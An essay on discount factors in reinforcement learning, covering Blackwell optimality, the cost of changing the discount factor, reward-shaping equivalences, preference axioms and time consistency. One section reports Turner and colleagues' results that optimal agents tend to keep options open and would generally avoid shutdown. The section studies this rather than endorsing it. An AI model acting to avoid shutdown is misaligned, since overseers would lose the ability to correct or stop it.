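Comparing every pair of policies soon becomes impossible. A process with 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion policies, but each one has only 40 neighbours that differ from it in a single state. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?*, use Smallwood's result to find the intervals in which a given policy is optimal:

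1. List the policies that differ from the given one in a single state.
2. For each of them, write down the condition for a tie: difference in immediate reward + γ × difference in expected return from the next state = 0. Both expected returns assume that the agent follows the given policy from the next state on.
3. Multiply out the fractions to get a polynomial in γ, and find its roots between 0 and 1.
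4. Keep the roots at which the given policy is optimal, then check whether it is also optimal between them.

For the decision at step 2, the condition is 30 − γ × 80γ³ = 0, which gives a boundary at γ ≈ 0.783. The last step is necessary because some ties are between two policies that are both worse than a third. For example, at γ ≈ 0.718, taking the 11 is as good as waiting for the 80, but taking the 30 is better than either, at about 15.5.

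High-degree polynomials have no general formula for their roots, but a computer can locate each root as precisely as needed by repeatedly halving an interval and using Sturm's theorem to count the roots in each half.

Checking the neighbours is enough because a policy is optimal exactly when no change to its action in a single state would improve it. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves this from first principles.

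Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, worked out the intervals for a standard textbook problem about a taxi driver. The problem has three states with two actions in each, and the next state depends partly on chance.

| Discount factor | Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Action in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | First | First | First |
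| 0.14 to 0.52 | First | Second | First |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | First | Second | Second |
| 0.79 to 1 | Second | Second | Second |

In every state, the second action gives a smaller immediate reward but makes the driver more likely to be in state 2, where the rewards are highest. In state 2, it gives 15 points instead of 16, and the driver stays there with probability 7/8. Even quite an impatient driver chooses it there. The immediate reward drops by 3 points in state 3 and by 5.25 points in state 1, so the driver has to be more patient to choose the second action in those states.

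A policy can be optimal in more than one interval of discount factors. In an example from *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023), an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or wait one step for a reward of 6 and then lose 8 a step later. Waiting is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. If the agent's discount factor drifted from 0.2 to 0.6, its best policy would be to take the reward immediately at the start and end of the drift, but to wait while the factor was between 1/4 and 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate like this any number of times, with the boundaries at any chosen discount factors. So to judge a gradual change, we need to know all the boundaries between the old and new factors.

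### The last interval

The best policy in the last interval is the Blackwell-optimal one, which stays optimal however close γ comes to 1. In the three-offer example, this policy is to wait for the 80. Agents with factors of 0.8, 0.99 and 0.9999 all follow it, even though their effective horizons are 5, 100 and 10,000 steps. Blackwell optimality is also more selective than average reward, which is zero for every plan in this example.

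An engineer who wants a Blackwell-optimal policy has to know how high to set the discount factor. Choosing a value from which that policy stays optimal may not be enough, because another policy can tie with it at a higher value. Grand-Clément and Petrik show this by adding a third option to their example. The option pays 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two, so it is worth exactly 1 at γ = 3/4 and less at every other factor. Taking the reward of 1 now is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, but at γ = 3/4 a computer could return the third option instead. The lowest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal is therefore 3/4, which Grand-Clément and Petrik call the Blackwell discount factor. They note that earlier work often overlooked the difference between these two thresholds.

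The last interval of discount factors can start very close to 1. If an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.001 at the next step, the interval starts at about 0.999, and it would start even closer to 1 if the rewards differed by less. A general limit on where the interval starts therefore has to depend on the sizes of the rewards and probabilities.

Grand-Clément and Petrik derived such a limit from the minimum distance between the roots of a polynomial. The three-offer process has eight states (one for each step from 0 to 6, and one for the end). For a process like this, their formula guarantees only that the last interval starts below a number within 10⁻¹³⁰ of 1, while the interval actually starts at 0.783.

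Allamigeon and colleagues got a much better bound by comparing only policies that differ in one state, which gives simpler polynomials. For the three-offer process, these polynomials have degree at most 7 and no coefficient larger than 20,160. By Cauchy's bound on roots, the last interval then starts at a discount factor of at most about 0.99995.

But for some processes with chance transitions, the effective horizon must be on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, where n is the number of states, according to earlier work cited by Allamigeon and colleagues. For 60 states, that is about a million steps, so we can't assume that a factor such as 0.99 is already in the last interval.

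### Cut-off planning horizons

With a cut-off planning horizon, we can find the boundaries without algebra. In the three-offer example, the agent makes a plan at step 0 and keeps to it. Its best plan changes from taking the 11 to taking the 30 when its horizon reaches two steps, and to taking the 80 when it reaches six (three and seven if we count the present step). Lengthening the horizon from two steps to five therefore doesn't change the plan.

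Smallwood's result doesn't carry over to cut-off horizons in general, because a process that never ends may have no last interval. Suppose an agent can choose between two endless series of rewards:

- Series A: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …
- Series B: 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

The running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 for A and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7 for B. The agent therefore prefers A if it sums rewards over an odd number of steps and B if it sums them over an even number, however long its horizon is. An agent that uses exponential discounting instead of a finite horizon prefers A at every discount factor below 1.

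### The same policy does not mean the same objective

Agents with discount factors of 0.65 and 0.75 both take the 30 in the three-offer example. But suppose they can have a reward of 0.7 now or 1 at the next step. The later reward is worth 0.65 to the first agent and 0.75 to the second, so the first takes the 0.7 and the second waits.

We can separate any two discount factors by offering a choice between x now and 1 at the next step, with x between the two factors. An agent is indifferent when its factor is exactly x, so the agent with the lower factor takes x and the other waits. The agents' identical behaviour in the three-offer example shows only that both factors lie between 0.606 and 0.783.

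A choice can separate two agents only if it has a boundary between their factors. In an example from Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues, an agent can have a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 at every later step. The later rewards are worth γ/(1 − γ) in total, so the boundary is at 1/2. This choice separates an agent with a factor of 0.4 from one with 0.6, but not 0.65 from 0.75. (Researchers also use such boundaries to infer an unknown discount factor from an agent's policy.)

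In the three-offer example, raising the discount factor from 0.65 to 0.75 changes the agent's second choice from the 11 to the 80, because the two are tied at about 0.718. The agent still takes the 30, but if "objective" means the ranking of all policies, its objective has changed.

A changed policy doesn't prove that the discount factor has changed. At a discount factor where the best policy changes, the old and new policies are equally good, and an agent could switch between them for no reason. The switch is evidence of a different objective only if the old policy was strictly better under the old objective.

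### What the change costs

We can measure how much a change matters by letting the old agent judge the new policy:

Cost = return of the old policy − return of the new policy, both calculated with the old discount factor

Going from 0.8 to 0.75 costs the old agent 1.77. It valued its own plan at 20.97, and to it the 30 is worth only 19.2. Here are some other changes in the three-offer example:

| Old factor | New factor | Value of the old policy to the old agent | Value of the new policy to the old agent | Cost | Cost as a share of the old value |
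|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 12.68 | 12.68 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.78 | 0.79 | 18.25 | 18.02 | 0.24 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 20.97 | 19.2 | 1.77 | 8% |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 16.88 | 14.24 | 2.64 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20.97 | 11 | 9.97 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 11 | 1.25 | 9.75 | 89% |

The size of a change in γ is a poor guide to how much the agent loses. It can lose nothing from a change of 0.1, but it loses something from a change of 0.01 that crosses a point where the best policy changes. The loss also depends on the direction of the change. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would lose almost everything it values if a patient agent took over its decisions, while an agent with a factor of 0.8 would lose about half if an impatient agent took over.

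The agent's behaviour changes abruptly at a boundary, but under exponential discounting the cost doesn't. Just before the boundary, the old agent is almost indifferent between the two policies, so a small step across it costs very little. Gan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If no reward is larger than M in size, then changing the discount factor from γ to γ′ changes the value of any fixed policy by at most

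2M × (number of states) × |γ − γ′| / [(1 − larger factor)³ × (1 − smaller factor)]

The limit shrinks to zero as the two factors approach each other, but it is far too loose to predict an actual cost. It gives 32,000 for the move from 0.8 to 0.75 in the three-offer process, where the actual cost is 1.77. Adding up the differences between the two sets of weights gives a tighter limit, M|γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)], which is 80 here. Both limits are far above the actual cost because they cover the case of a large reward at every step.

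With a cut-off horizon, even a one-step change can make the old agent lose much of the value it expected. Shortening the horizon from six steps to five loses the old agent 50 of the 80 it expected. Lengthening it from five to six loses the old agent all 30, because the old agent gives no weight to a reward at step 6.

The percentages in the table depend on where the scale of returns starts. If every plan also came with a guaranteed bonus, the losses would stay the same but the percentages would fall. Turner (2022) avoids this problem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* by dividing the loss by the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. The worst plan for both the 0.75 and the 0.8 agent is to take the 11. Going from 0.8 to 0.75 therefore loses 18 per cent of the difference between best and worst, and the reverse change loses 45 per cent.

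The old agent's standard is not always the right way to measure the loss. If the discount factor is only a training setting, the designers' score matters more, and if that score is undiscounted reward, the move from 0.8 to 0.75 loses 50 of 80 points. If the factor fell because the agent corrected its estimate of its survival, the old valuation of 20.97 was based on a wrong estimate, and giving up the 80 points is not a real loss.

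### Longer horizons and keeping options open

Sometimes we want to know what a more patient agent would tend to do without knowing its reward function. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which actions are optimal for most reward functions. It defines an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by the best return it can get from there, averaged over many reward functions and rescaled. Reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of versions of that function. The paper counts an action as optimal for most reward functions if, for any starting reward function, at least as many of these versions favour the action as favour the alternative.

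One of their results holds at every discount factor. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, and the agent can't reach either set of options by another route. Then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. The result only applies if the copied options closely match the originals, including in their timing, and in many environments they don't.

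Their other main result has conditions that are easier to meet, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. For most reward functions, these agents end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes. Shutdown is often a single outcome that the agent can never leave, while staying active keeps many outcomes open. Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents would generally avoid shutdown if they could.

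A small example shows how the discount factor, γ, affects which action is likely to be best. An agent can go left to a dead end, which gives the same reward at every step for ever, or right to a junction, which gives a reward once and then lets the agent choose between two other dead ends. If the reward in each of these four places is a random number between 0 and 1, going right is better with probability 1/2 + γ/6. When γ is 0, only the next reward matters, so the two directions are equally likely to be best. The probability rises to 63 per cent at γ = 0.8 and approaches two thirds as γ approaches 1, because the better of two dead ends gives more reward on average than a single one.

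An agent can still give up options as it becomes more patient. Suppose the reward is 1 at the junction, 0.5 at the left dead end and 0.2 at the other two. An impatient agent goes right to get the reward of 1, which also keeps its options open. When γ is above 0.625, it goes left and gives them up. If we know the reward function, we should calculate the switching points instead of relying on what holds for most reward functions.

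It is also unclear how far the results for average reward apply to discount factors just below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that their measure of power varies continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at factors close enough to 1. But they only conjecture that optimal policies at such factors tend to seek power by accumulating resources. Blackwell optimality partly connects these factors to the average-reward results, because for any given reward function, the best policy also maximises average reward once γ is high enough. The threshold depends on the reward function, and no single value below 1 is high enough for all reward functions.

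Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and often see only part of their environment. Counting reward functions also treats every reassignment of the rewards as equally likely, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely in practice than others.

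## Try to rewrite the change as a change of reward

Suppose an agent's discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.75, and it now ranks all policies exactly as it would if the factor had stayed at 0.8 and its rewards had changed in some way. The change can then be described as either less patience or different rewards. Someone who takes "objective" to mean the reward function alone would say that the objective changed only under the second description, which would be odd because both describe the same agent. Whether such rewards exist depends on what they are allowed to vary with.

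### Rewards that depend on the date

If rewards may depend on the date, the rewriting is easy. Multiply each reward due at step t by (new factor/old factor)^t. The old factor then gives it the weight it would have had under the new one:

old^t × (new/old)^t × r = new^t × r

To make an agent with a factor of 0.8 choose as if its factor were 0.75, the three offers have to change as follows:

| Offer | Multiplier | Rewritten offer | Value at 0.8 |
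|---|---|---|---|
| 11 at step 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 30 at step 2 | (0.75/0.8)² ≈ 0.879 | 26.4 | 16.88 |
| 80 at step 6 | (0.75/0.8)⁶ ≈ 0.679 | 54.3 | 14.24 |

The values in the last column exactly match those that an agent with a discount factor of 0.75 gives the original offers. The match holds for every policy, including gambles, and persists at later steps. At step 2, for example, the agent compares 26.4 now with 54.3 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 22.2 and takes the smaller, earlier reward, as the 0.75 agent would.

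In the other direction, from 0.75 to 0.8, the offers grow to 34.1 and 117.8. In a process that never ends, the multiplier grows without limit. A steady reward of 1 would have to grow to about 635 by step 100. The return stays finite, but the rewards become unbounded, which the usual definition of a decision process doesn't allow. A cut-off can make the rewriting impossible, because a reward with a weight of zero adds nothing to the return, whatever the multiplier.

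The method works because the return is a sum of products of a weight and a reward, so we can move any factor from one to the other. This is a weak reason to call a change of patience a change of reward. The rewritten offer of 54.3 is smaller than 80 only because it comes late, so the rewards now contain the time preference. A defender of the narrow usage can fairly reply that a reward function that depends on the date is not a reward function in their sense.

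### Rewards that depend only on the state

In a standard decision process, the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, but not on the date. This makes no difference in the three-offer example, because each state occurs at only one date. The difficulty arises when the agent can reach the same state at different dates.

Suppose there is only one offer, a reward of 30, and the agent can take it now or at any later step. To make a discount factor of 0.8 equivalent to one of 0.75, we would have to set the reward to 30 at step 0, 28.1 at step 1 and 26.4 at step 2. But the offer and the state are the same at every step, so the reward can have only one size.

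A designer could also try charging the agent for waiting. A charge of 1.5 per step gives these values:

| Agent | Take at step 0 | Take at step 1 | Take at step 2 | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 30 | 22.5 | 16.88 | 7.5 | 5.63 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 19.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 with the charge | 30 | 22.5 | 16.5 | 7.5 | 6 |

The charge corrects the first drop but not the second. At a factor of 0.8, the first drop is always 1.25 times the second, whatever the size of the offer and the charge. At 0.75, it is 1.33 times the second. This difference can change whether the agent accepts a gamble. Suppose the agent can either take the 30 at step 1 for certain, or accept a gamble that gives it the 30 at step 0 with a 44 per cent chance and at step 2 otherwise. The 0.75 agent gambles, because the gamble is worth 22.65 to it and the certain plan is worth 22.5. The 0.8 agent declines,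 with or without the charge. No other offer or charge would make it gamble, as long as it still prefers to have the reward sooner.

These plans require an agent that can count steps. If its policy could depend only on the state, it could vary only its chance of taking the offer at each step. Both agents would prefer a higher chance, so the example would not distinguish them.

The charge does preserve the best policy, and this holds in general. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considers any preferences that satisfy a set of axioms and have a best policy. For every fixed discount factor below 1, he proves, exactly one reward function makes the same policy best and gives the same value to each action followed by the best policy. The formula is

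New reward for an action = its value under the original preferences − γ × expected value of the next state

For the three-offer example, this leaves the offers at 11, 30 and 80 and adds a penalty for each step of waiting. The penalty is 5 per cent of the next state's value to the 0.75 agent, because the factors differ by 0.05. It starts at about 1.13 at step 0 and reaches 4 at step 5. An agent with a factor of 0.8 then takes the 30 and values this plan at 16.88, as the 0.75 agent does.

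The rest of the ranking changes, though. With the charges, the plan to wait for the 80 is worth 13.88 instead of 14.24. A coin toss between taking the 11 and going for the 30 is worth 13.94 under both descriptions. The 0.75 agent therefore ranks waiting for the 80 above the coin toss, while the agent with the charges ranks it below. Pitis warns that such reversals among suboptimal policies could be serious, because an agent may never find the best policy.

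Every change of discount factor is equivalent to some change of reward if an objective is only a best policy, but if it is a ranking of all policies, some changes of discount factor have no equivalent among rewards that don't depend on the date.

### Which reward functions are equivalent

We can also hold the discount factor fixed and ask which reward functions amount to the same objective. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for policy orderings. In a given finite environment, with every state reachable and a given discount factor, two reward functions produce the same ordering if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other:

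- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Redistribution over next states** moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 can become 5 and 5.
- **Potential shaping** assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

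Potential shaping does not change the ranking of policies, because its terms cancel along any path. The agent gains γ times a state's potential on entering the state and loses the full potential on leaving it one step later. Discounting multiplies the later loss by γ, so it cancels the gain. Only the starting state's potential is left over, and this is the same for every policy.

Proving that nothing else preserves the ordering is harder. A policy's expected return is a sum over all state-action pairs, where each term is the pair's expected reward times the discounted number of times the policy uses that pair. With S states and A actions there are S × A pairs, but these discounted counts vary across policies in only S × (A − 1) independent directions. That leaves S directions in which the rewards can change without affecting the ordering. Potential shaping accounts for all of them, since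 it has one free number per state.

The discount factor appears in the formula for potential shaping, so the set of equivalent reward functions changes with it. Suppose a designer of the three-offer example adds a reward of −160 when the agent starts to wait and +200 one step later. This is potential shaping for a factor of 0.8, with a potential of −200 on the state at step 1 and zero elsewhere. At 0.8 the additions cancel, because −160 + 0.8 × 200 = 0. At 0.75 they come to −160 + 0.75 × 200 = −10, so any plan that involves waiting loses 10:

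| Plan | 0.8, original rewards | 0.8, with additions | 0.75, original rewards | 0.75, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Take the 30 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.88 | 6.88 |
| Wait for the 80 | 20.97 | 20.97 | 14.24 | 4.24 |
| Choice | 80 | 80 | 30 | 11 |

At 0.8, the two reward functions rank all policies identically, so by the policy-ordering definition they are the same objective. Yet when the factor falls to 0.75, one agent takes the 30 and the other takes the 11. We therefore can't work out what a less patient version of an agent would do from its present ranking of policies, however completely we know it. We also need to know which of the equivalent reward functions the agent has. (For the same reason, someone who infers a reward function from behaviour at one discount factor can't safely use it at another.)

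A smaller change of discount factor doesn't remove the problem, because the additions can be larger. If the factor changes from 0.8 to 0.799, additions of −16,000 and +20,000 would lower a waiting agent's discounted total by 20. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly equal discount factors would lead to similar policies, and left the question for later work. Their 2024 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for identical policy orderings, to 1, for opposite ones. Among all the reward functions that are equivalent at one discount factor, the distances at any other factor, however close, extend to the maximum of 1. The result excludes only environments where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

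This is consistent with the earlier finding that a small change in the discount factor causes only a small loss, because that finding was about one reward function at a time and the limit on the loss grew with the largest reward. Shaping can make rewards as large as we like without changing the ordering at the original factor. A small change of factor is therefore still safe if we know the rewards and they are moderate, but knowing only the ordering isn't enough to assure us of that.

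Engineers often use potential shaping to help an agent learn faster by rewarding progress. If they then change the discount factor, they also need to recalculate the shaping. With a discount factor of 0.75, the −160 in the example should become −150. If they leave it at −160, they change the task as well as the agent's patience.

### Rewards on a single transition

Skalse and Abate point out an exception for reward functions that reward only one transition, meaning a move from one state to another by a particular action. No two of these reward functions differ by potential shaping, so the problem of the −160 and +200 cannot arise. Skalse and Abate add that the discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal.

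This is right if the results of actions are certain, because the best policy for a single prize is then to reach it as soon as possible, at any discount factor above 0. But it can fail when chance is involved. Suppose a fast route reaches a prize of 80 at step 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends with nothing, while a slow route reaches the same prize at step 4 for certain. The slow route is better at a discount factor of 0.8 (32.8 to 30.7), but the fast route is better at 0.75 (27 to 25.3). Skalse and Abate (2024) say only that a method for inferring rewards "may be robust" to a wrong discount factor in this case.

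Even in a deterministic environment, the exception doesn't cover the whole ranking. The offer of 30 that stays open is a reward on a single transition, yet the agents with discount factors of 0.75 and 0.8 disagreed about the 44 per cent gamble. The exception doesn't apply at all to the three-offer example, which has three rewarded transitions.

### The case for counting discounting among preferences

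The attempts at rewriting treat the reward as basic and the discount factor as something to be absorbed into it. The axiomatic approach starts instead from preferences and derives both. Pitis considers preferences between "prospects", each of which is a state together with a policy to follow from there. He requires them to satisfy seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, and the others are:

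- The agent is indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that will never occur.
- The agent ranks plans for the next step now, before it knows which state it will reach, as it will rank them once it has acted but still doesn't know.
- If two policies agree for long enough, the difference between their values becomes negligible.

From these he derives a formula for the value of taking an action and then following a policy:

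Value now = reward for the action + discount for the action × expected value from the next state

The discount comes from the second of the three axioms, which requires the agent's values for plans now and its values at the next step to rank the plans, and gambles between them, in the same way. By expected-utility theory, two such sets of values can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The constant is the reward for the current action, and the multiplier is the discount. Both therefore describe how preferences at one step relate to preferences at the next, and the derivation gives no reason to call one the objective and the other a method of pursuing it.

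The axioms don't require the discount to be the same for every action. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks for ever along one of three parallel paths on the side of a cliff. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying on the high path for ever has a utility of 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. He also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. None of these utilities looks irrational, but no reward function with a fixed discount factor can reproduce them all if the state is just the agent's current path.

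With a fixed discount factor, the utilities of short stays conflict with those of endless ones. The utility lost by delaying a jump for one step determines the reward for a step on that path, and that reward determines the value of staying there for ever. At a factor of 0.9, this gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path. Both values are wrong, and they rank the paths in the wrong order, as happens at every fixed factor. If each action can have its own discount, short and endless stays no longer constrain each other in this way, and the utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

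The discount for some actions can even be greater than 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier economists had ruled this out by assuming that every imaginable sequence of states and actions has a bounded utility, including one that repeats the same action forever. Pitis replies that many of these sequences are impossible, such as a chess game in which White plays the same pawn move on every turn, so an agent doesn't need to value them.

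Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and cover discounted, average and episodic reward together. They state the conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's reward hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude some goals. A reward function can't represent the goals of an agent that regards two outcomes as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good, or of an agent whose values can't be measured on a common scale.

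The two approaches disagree about whether preferences should be over histories or prospects. A later paper, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), objects to using histories. People often judge a course of events partly by what could have happened, as when a reckless driver arrives safely, so it is unclear that preferences over bare histories should obey the standard axioms. Prospects avoid this problem because their outcomes are still uncertain. But Pitis acknowledges that prospects also have a weakness, because an agent only ever chooses between prospects that begin in the same state. To compare prospects that begin in different states, he imagines the agent choosing before it knows where it will start.

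These imagined comparisons matter because without them we could rescale the values in each state separately and adjust the discounts to compensate. This is how the rewritten offers of 26.4 and 54.3 could represent a factor of 0.75 as a factor of 0.8. If the agent can return to a state, its real choices determine the total discount for the round trip, as in the example of the offer that stays open. The axioms therefore give good grounds for treating discounting as part of an agent's preferences, but if no state recurs, the agent's choices alone don't determine a particular discount factor.

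### Combining objectives with different discount factors

If discount factors belong to preferences, an agent that serves several people or purposes may have to combine different ones. Pitis shows that this is harder than adding up rewards. His example is an agent that can either work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working gives a reward of 0.3, with a factor of 0.9, because the benefits of work done tomorrow matter almost as much as those of work done today. If the agent simply adds the two discounted sums, its plans have these values:

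| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It keeps postponing work and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids the problem in general. He assumes that the individual and combined preferences all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that the combined agent ranks tomorrow's plans today as it will tomorrow. He also requires it to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every state. Write w₁ and w₂ for the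 weights, γ₁ and γ₂ for the individual discount factors, and γ for the combined one. Carrying the weighted sum forward one step requires

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

If both weights are non-zero, both objectives must have the same discount factor. A household robot can therefore combine two people's wishes in this way only if the two people are equally patient.

The proposed solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. At each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by the ratio of that objective's discount factor to the combined one. Suppose the combined factor is 1 and both weights start at 1. After the first step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent now goes to work as planned.

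After t steps, each weight is its original value times (individual factor/combined factor)^t, the same multiplier that turned the offers of 30 and 80 into 26.4 and 54.3. The reward for playing therefore depends on how much time has passed, so the state has to include one extra number for each objective. For the work-and-play agent, play's weight is 0.03 and work's is 0.59 after five steps. An observer who saw the agent stop playing and start working might conclude that it had become more patient, although its objectives and their discount factors had not changed.

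The axioms don't determine the combined discount factor. Pitis mentions using the highest individual factor, which is 0.9 here, or adjusting the weights at each step so that they add to 1, but recommends neither. With a combined factor of 0.9, the weights after one step would be about 0.56 and 1 instead of 0.5 and 0.9. Their ratio is the same, so the agent makes the same choices. The combined factor, unlike the individual ones, is therefore partly a matter of convention.

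The solution also gives the first step's preferences control over everything that follows, which is hard to justify if the people the agent serves change their minds or new people replace them. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the agent gradually forgets its old weights and returns to current ones. He tests it on a version of the example in which the agent slowly comes to prefer occasional play. Keeping the original weights forever gives the first step a value of 3.2, and using only current weights gives it 2.635. If the agent retains 90 per cent of the accumulated weights at each step, the value is 3.105, and the agent still changes to occasional play later.

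### Can reward and environment carry all time preference?

Some researchers prefer to leave discounting out of the objective and represent everything about time in the reward and the environment. Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, for example, has no discounting and includes only environments where the total reward is bounded.

Reward alone is enough if the goal is just one particular policy. In a construction from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it doesn't. In a process that never ends, the prescribed policy is then best at every discount factor. If the process can end, the rewards have to continue afterwards, or the agent may deviate from the policy to prolong the process. This construction requires the designer to know the right policy beforehand, and the rewards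 specify nothing beyond that policy. When goals are preferences instead, the paper finds that reward may not be enough. The agent may also need a discount that can vary from step to step, as a second signal that multiplies future rewards.

We can also change the environment instead of the reward. A constant risk of ending acts like a lower discount factor, so keeping the factor at 0.8 and adding a survival chance of 0.9375 per step gives an effective factor of 0.75. This works even when states recur, because the risk accumulates with time and so the rewards don't have to depend on it. The agent now has an 88 per cent chance of surviving to step 2 and a 68 per cent chance of surviving to step 6. These probabilities are the same as the multipliers from the date-dependent rewards.

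This method can lower a discount factor but not raise it, because going from 0.75 to 0.8 would require a survival chance of about 107 per cent. Someone who starts with no discounting can avoid this problem by representing 0.8 and 0.75 as survival chances of 80 and 75 per cent. But they still can't represent the discount factors above 1 that Pitis's axioms allow.

A more serious objection is that the added risk may not exist. If the agent's impatience is pure time preference, the rewritten environment misdescribes the agent's situation. It would also lead us to expect, wrongly, that the agent would give up reward to make the process last. If we stipulate that no action or evidence can affect the risk, we have only renamed the discount factor.

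Rewriting the change as a reward has a similar drawback. Reward functions are used partly because they are meant to carry over to new situations, so that an agent can pursue the same goal there. The charges for waiting in the three-offer example do not carry over. Suppose the last offer rises from 80 to 93. An agent with a factor of 0.75 still takes the 30 at step 2, because waiting is worth only 29.4. An agent with a factor of 0.8 and the old charges values waiting at 30.6, so it waits for the 93. To keep the two agents making the same choices, the designer would have to recalculate the charges each time an offer changed, while the discount factor of 0.75 would need no adjustment.

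## Check whether the agent keeps its plans as time passes

An agent can change its plan even if its rewards, discount function and information stay the same. If it weights rewards by their delay from the present, each step brings every future reward closer and changes that reward's weight. When the weights of two rewards grow in different proportions, the agent may come to prefer the one it had planned to give up. An agent is time-consistent if the plan it judges best now is still the one it judges best when the time comes to carry it out.

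The hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1 + t) is not. At step 0 of the three-offer example it plans to wait for the 80, but its valuations shift as the offers get closer:

| Present step | The 11 | The 30 at step 2 | The 80 at step 6 | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 30/3 = 10 | 80/7 ≈ 11.43 | Wait for the 80 |
| 1 | gone | 30/2 = 15 | 80/6 ≈ 13.33 | Take the 30 |
| 2 | gone | 30 | 80/5 = 16 | Take the 30 |

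The agent's preference has changed by step 1, and at step 2 it takes the 30, which it ranked last at step 0, below the 11 it turned down. An exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.8 values the 30 and the 80 at 19.2 and 20.97 at step 0, 24 and 26.21 at step 1, and 30 and 32.77 at step 2. Both values grow by a quarter at each step, so their order never changes.

Some other hyperbolic agents keep their plans in this example. With weights 1/(1 + kt), the reversal happens only if k is between about 0.42 and 1.05. Below that range the agent waits for the 80 as planned, and above it, it takes the 11 at once. So an agent that keeps its plans in one environment may still have weights that would make it abandon a plan in another.

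### Strotz's theorem

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discount functions rule out such changes of plan. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period, faces no risk, learns nothing new, and can revise the plan at any moment. He proved that if the weight on future consumption depends only on how far off it is, only exponential discounting guarantees that the person will keep the original plan.

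The reasoning is short if time passes in steps. At step 0, the agent gives a reward due at step t the weight d(t). At step 1 the same reward is one step closer, so its weight is d(t − 1). The ranking of the remaining plans is safe if all the remaining weights have grown by the same factor c:

d(t − 1) = c × d(t) for every t from 1 onwards

Each weight is then 1/c times the one before, so d(t) = (1/c)^t, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/c. An agent that doesn't discount, with γ = 1, also keeps its plans. Strotz illustrates this with someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. Under exponential discounting, the relative importance of the two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person keeps the division.

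The theorem covers only weights that depend on delay from the present. Strotz contrasts these with weights attached to a calendar date. He might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. Only the first reason grows stronger as the day approaches. He puts nearness in the discount function and the birthday in the utility function, which he allows to differ from date to date.

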